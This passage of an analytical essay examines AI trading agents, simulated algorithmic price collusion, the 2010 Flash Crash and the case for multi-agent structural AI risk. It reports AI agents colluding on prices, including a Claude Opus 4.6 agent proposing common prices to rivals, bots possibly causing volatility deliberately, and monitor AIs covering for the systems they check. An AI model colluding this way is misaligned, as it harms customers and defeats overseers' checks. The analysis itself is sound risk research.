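All the collusion, bubbles and withdrawals described here took place in simulations. Firms also use learning programs in real markets, but this is not evidence that the programs collude there. Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that relies on reinforcement learning, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI for trading. Goldstein says that limited data hinder empirical research, and that early theoretical work suggests humans may keep an advantage over trading algorithms in many cases. In *The downside of AI for investment analysis*, Klement (2026) wrote in November that AI-driven investing was not yet a major share of market activity.

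The speculators in the first study also needed long simulated training, between 20 million and 50 billion periods, before they settled. That length is not a great obstacle, since 1,000 such sessions took at most six hours on 400 processor cores, and trading firms already train programs in simulated markets. It is less clear whether programs trained by separate firms would still coordinate when they met, since the Q-learning sellers lost most of their coordination with new partners. More advanced methods might also behave differently. Most economic research on learning agents has used the simple table-based form of Q-learning, according to *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025).

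Collusion in financial markets does not require AI. Dou and colleagues cite Christie and Schultz's 1994 study of Nasdaq dealers who avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. Simulations of speculators show that programs can collude without communicating, but not that they would do so more often than the people they replace.

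A report by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system, nevertheless argued that trading bots might adopt similar strategies and amplify market movements, according to Gizmodo's *Autonomous AI Could Wreak Havoc on Stock Market, Bank of England Warns*. The report also said bots might learn that volatility is profitable and deliberately cause it. The planning speculators have since done something close to this in simulation.

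The Bank of England's concern about the pace of change grew during 2026. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 29 June, deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that the length of software task AI models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024. She thought progress might have sped up further since then and told central banks to prepare for more surprises. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The simulations make each of these dangers plausible but do not show how likely it is.

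In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, presented at the Jackson Hole meeting of central bankers in August, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) argued that AI agents can learn how people think while people may be unable to predict the agents. Prices would then become harder to interpret, and central banks would be at a disadvantage in markets. He proposed simpler rules for central banks and keeping some markets separate so that people can still run them if the automated ones fail. His argument is a conjecture about future agents, but a human fallback would also help in crashes like the one in 2010.

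Regulators who want to detect such behaviour may have to look at how prices move over time. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* shows that they need a statistic that depends on the order of price changes, such as the variance ratio. If successive changes are unrelated, the variance of ten-minute price changes should be about ten times that of one-minute changes. A higher figure means that rises tend to follow rises and falls tend to follow falls, as in a bubble that speculators build by attracting trend followers. This does not show whether people or programs started the trend.

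## The argument from markets to structural risk from advanced AI

Researchers who study AI risk use these market cases to argue about agents that may never trade shares, such as software that buys insurance, negotiates contracts or manages electricity for its owner. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), an article for a general audience, compares the danger to a flash crash outside finance, caused by huge numbers of agents "each doing exactly what it's meant to".

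### What risk researchers take from the cases

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, the 2025 survey led by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the fullest version of the argument. It describes three ways in which a group of agents can fail:

- Miscoordination: the agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. In one of the survey's experiments, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One had learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40.
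- Conflict: the agents' goals partly differ, and they reach an outcome that could be better for some and worse for none. When language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake, even the most advanced preserved the resource only 54 percent of the time.
- Collusion: the agents cooperate where people want them to compete. The survey's real-world example is the German petrol stations.

It also lists seven conditions that make failures more likely: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, a lack of trust or reliable commitments, goals or abilities that only the group has, and weak security between agents. The survey puts the Flash Crash under network effects and destabilising dynamics, but not under any of the three kinds of failure. This makes sense, because the traders had no shared task to fail at and were not conspiring.

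Hammond and colleagues conclude from the pricing studies that AI systems can collude even if their developers never intended it. They apply this to AI safety, where several proposals for controlling advanced systems use one AI to check another and would fail if the two cooperated against the people in charge. The petrol stations are weak evidence for that danger, because each station profited from high prices, whereas an AI overseer gains from covering for another system only if its training rewards it for doing so.

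They conclude from the Flash Crash that competition pushes firms to use agents too fast for people to supervise, so instability may spread as these agents do. They correctly say that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. They are less careful when they attribute the surge in trading volume to these traders, whose share of the day's volume fell.

In *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, Chiodo and Müller (2025) use "collision" for harmful encounters between programs that may have no information about each other. Their main examples include the $23 million book on Amazon. They calculate that if the two sellers had repriced ten times a second instead of once a day, a $20 book would have passed $2 million within five seconds. Knight Capital's loss, another of their examples, fits this definition poorly because one firm's faulty software installation caused it.

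Chiodo and Müller also point out that the number of possible encounters grows much faster than the number of systems. N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 systems form 190 pairs and 40 form 780. They infer that making half of all systems safe would deal with about three quarters of the pairs, since only a quarter would have no safe member. This assumes that one safe member is enough, as it would have been for the booksellers, since either could have stopped the spiral with a price ceiling. It was not enough in 2010, when a trader that switched off its program would have removed another buyer from a falling market.

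Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report commissioned by the Australian government, cite both the petrol stations and the Flash Crash. They accept that runs and crashes are old phenomena, but argue that feedback loops as fast as those in high-frequency trading could now arise elsewhere. For example, an energy company might cut its price slightly, and a huge number of customers' shopping agents might switch to it at once. If the company raised its price to cope with the demand, all the agents would move to the next cheapest company, which would then face the same problem.

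### The argument in four premises

Together these works suggest the following argument:

1. Systems that each do what their owners want can jointly cause harm.
2. Agents will become more capable and more numerous, and will interact faster and in more areas of life.
3. Tests of each agent on its own will miss harm that comes from their interaction.
4. In some of those areas, the harm could be too large or too sudden to repair.

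The first three premises lead to the conclusion that harm from interacting agents will grow unless people test and govern agents as a group. The fourth is needed for the stronger conclusion that such harm could be catastrophic.

The market cases support the first premise well. The colluding programs did what their owners wanted, and the owners' customers bore the expense. In 2010 the mutual fund's program followed its instructions, although the fund lost heavily as a result.

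The second premise is a forecast, so it rests on evidence about adoption and can't be established by past crashes. Reid and colleagues report that companies already use language-model agents to serve customers and write software, and that some agents deal with unknown parties on the open internet. Agents could also cause trouble in new areas without being especially intelligent. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town and later cancels all but one. Restaurants can offer free reservations partly because few people would bother to do this by hand.

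More capable agents will not necessarily make every failure worse. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce miscoordination, but not to remove the conflict of interest behind collusion. The pricing experiments show no clear trend with capability, since sellers using GPT-5.2 still overcharged but earned less than sellers using GPT-4.

Experiments directly support the third premise. GPT-4 held back output when it faced another GPT-4 agent, but not when its rival always produced the competitive quantity. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a similar case from February 2026, which a test without rivals could not have revealed. Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending business, proposed common prices to rival agents and later wrote that "my pricing coordination worked".

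Small differences between agents can also matter far more in a group. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of language-model traders, uses a branching process to calculate when one compromised agent can start an outbreak. The same reasoning applies to ordinary mistakes. Suppose each agent sends its work to ten others, and each recipient has an 8 percent chance of repeating a mistake. One mistake then causes 0.8 more on average, and the chain ends after an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 mistakes in total. If the chance is 12 percent, each mistake causes 1.2 more on average, and a single mistake can spread to nearly a third of a large population. Someone testing only one agent might reasonably treat 8 and 12 percent as about the same.

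The premise holds only for tests that leave out other agents. The *Singapore Consensus 2026*, an international document on AI safety, has a companion report on agents that advises companies to test how agents interact even if each has passed its own safety tests. Reid and colleagues suggest that a company simulate plausible counterparts if it cannot test with its real ones. But such a test can be falsely reassuring. A short test with unfamiliar partners would have made the Q-learning sellers look almost competitive, although they soon learned to coordinate again.

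### Small losses and a quick recovery

The most obvious objection is that the observed harm was limited. Drivers paid a few cents more per litre, and share prices recovered within the hour. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) reserves "systemic risk" for events that affect an entire system or large parts of it. Higher petrol prices would not meet this definition, and the Flash Crash would meet it only briefly.

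A possible reply is that larger populations of agents could do more damage by the same mechanism. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, without an attacker, 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepen a crash the size of the one in 2010 from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. That loss is serious but smaller than the fall on 19 October 1987, when people did much of the selling. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests another way the harm could grow, in which a crash among AI agents spreads to a closely connected real economy. The 2010 crash shows how such an event might begin, but is not evidence that it would spread.

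The recovery also depended on conditions that may not exist elsewhere. Shares were still worth roughly what they had been worth an hour earlier, and people with money were willing to buy them. Collusion has no such correction, because sellers who can sustain a high price have no reason to lower it, so the harm can last for years without becoming dramatic.

### Prices to watch and exchanges that can halt trading

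Markets are unusually easy to monitor and stop, because everyone can see the price and an exchange can halt trading. If these safeguards kept the damage small, settings without them could be more dangerous. This is a possible reply to the objection that markets are too unusual to be good evidence about other settings.

Chiodo and Müller give a comparable example from electricity, in which suppliers each switch on customers' car chargers and appliances when demand is lowest. Suppose five suppliers each control devices that together draw 1 gigawatt, and the grid can absorb a sudden increase of 2 gigawatts. Any one supplier can safely switch on its devices at 2 a.m., but if all five do so at once, demand jumps by 5 gigawatts and the grid may fail. British grid operators already prepare for a similar surge when a popular television programme ends and viewers put their kettles on, but they can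 check the broadcast schedule in advance.

A power grid still has something like a price, because its frequency falls when demand exceeds supply, and it has an operator who can disconnect customers. Agents dealing with each other on the open internet may have neither a common signal nor a common authority, which is why Reid and colleagues consider such environments the hardest to govern.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the missing safeguards. Agents would work in controlled markets where a small tax on each interaction discourages large numbers of rapid transactions. Automatic circuit breakers would first slow down particular agents, then pause all non-essential activity if necessary. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single very capable system, because overseers can regulate visible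 transactions more easily than hidden reasoning. The Q-learning sellers are a reason not to rely too heavily on this visibility. Their transactions were completely visible, but Calvano and colleagues still had to force price cuts to find out what kept prices high.

Copying circuit breakers from stock exchanges would not be simple either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models circuit breakers as decisions made with partial information about the system. A halt needs an accurate signal, which the market-wide breaker lacked in August 2015. It must also cover connected systems, which the 2016 pause in sterling futures did not do.

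### Chosen disasters and simulated collusion

Researchers cite the Flash Crash because something went wrong, so it is not a randomly chosen example of how automated traders interact. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that they "almost entirely neglect" the possible benefits of groups of agents. A list of disasters would leave out cases such as Amazon, where sellers cut their prices by about 17 percent when they first adopted repricing tools.

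This objection does not affect the first premise, since one genuine case is enough to show that something can happen, but it does mean that the cases can't be used to estimate how often it happens. The German study is less vulnerable because it compares stations that adopted software with stations that did not, and includes markets where margins stayed the same. There may also be a bias in the opposite direction, because crashes are hard to miss while successful tacit collusion leaves no messages for investigators to find.

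Much of the evidence on collusion also comes from simulations, and their results can be unstable. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language-model sellers colluded in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five with strategic advice, and three of five when their assigned character cared about long-term benefits. These results cannot support the paper's suggestion that collusion may become much more likely as agents grow more capable, because the experiment varied the agents' instructions rather than their capability. With so few runs, even the difference between none and three could be due to chance.

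*Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) calls tacit collusion the leading concern about learning agents in financial markets, but the studies of trading agents it cites to support this are simulations. One of them found that sellers colluded more when they could communicate, and that instructions about oversight or urgency changed their behaviour. Simulations are good for identifying causes like these, because researchers can change one thing at a time, but they are much worse for predicting how much customers will lose in a real market, where firms choose the instructions and can switch the agents off.

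### What economics already explains

Economists had names for most of these failures long before AI. One is the externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents whose owners save money by not checking their work and leave others to bear the risk. It recommends standard remedies, such as liability and insurance, which would make owners pay for failures. If this idea and its remedies cover the problem, the phrase "structural AI risk" may add little.

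*Cognitive Debt* (2026) extends the economic approach to AI adoption. In its model, people adopt too much AI because each ignores the effect on the stability of the whole system. They also compete, so all would prefer that everyone use less AI, but anyone who cuts back alone falls behind. The resulting equilibrium is Pareto-inferior for the users themselves, as a bank run is for the lenders.

The label "structural risk" is also imprecise. Shah and colleagues say that the causes of structural risks extend over a long enough period that people, in principle, have plenty of time to counteract them. The gradual rise in petrol margins fits this description, but the 13-minute fall in 2010 fits only if its cause was the market's longstanding shortage of firms able to absorb a large sale.

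AI changes some of the quantities in the economic models, above all how similar the participants are. Suppose 100 agents each make the same bad decision in 1 percent of situations. If their errors are independent, all 100 will almost never be wrong together, but if they are copies of one model and receive the same data, they will all be wrong together in 1 percent of situations. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* therefore argues that when many agents share a model, the failure of any single agent is no longer the main danger.

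The label is also useful in practice because it directs safety researchers to a problem they had mostly left to others. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announces up to $10 million in joint funding for work on groups of agents, after the company spent a decade concentrating on individual models. Schmidt Sciences, one of the funders, expects market forces to solve only some of the problems. The market cases suggest which ones will remain, since a bookseller has every reason to fix a program that sets absurd prices, but a petrol station has no reason to fix one that raises its margin.

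### What would make a failure catastrophic

The fourth premise depends on conditions that were mostly absent from the market cases. The first is that the harm cannot be undone. Accenture's share price recovered from one cent to almost $40 in about a minute, but nobody can reverse a missile strike. Hammond and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, which would have guaranteed a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Less extreme actions can also be irreversible. Reid and colleagues note that a company cannot take back confidential data once its agent has passed them to another organisation.

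The second condition is that nobody can stop the process in time. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes, so an automatic shut-off after one minute might have limited the loss to $10 million. People may also fail to intervene when they have the power to. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, the operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it instead.

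The third is that people depend on the service for something essential, as hospitals depend on electricity. Few people need a correct share price within the hour. Dependence also makes the agents harder to halt, because switching off agents that run a power grid could itself cause a blackout. Chiodo and Müller point out that a blackout can disable the communication networks that suppliers would need to turn the appliances off.

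Dependence on agents can grow gradually as people stop practising the work agents do for them. In *Cognitive Debt*, each person weighs the loss of their own skills but not how that loss harms everyone else, who relied on them to notice errors. A society could therefore still have the legal authority to switch its agents off when it no longer has people who can take over their work.
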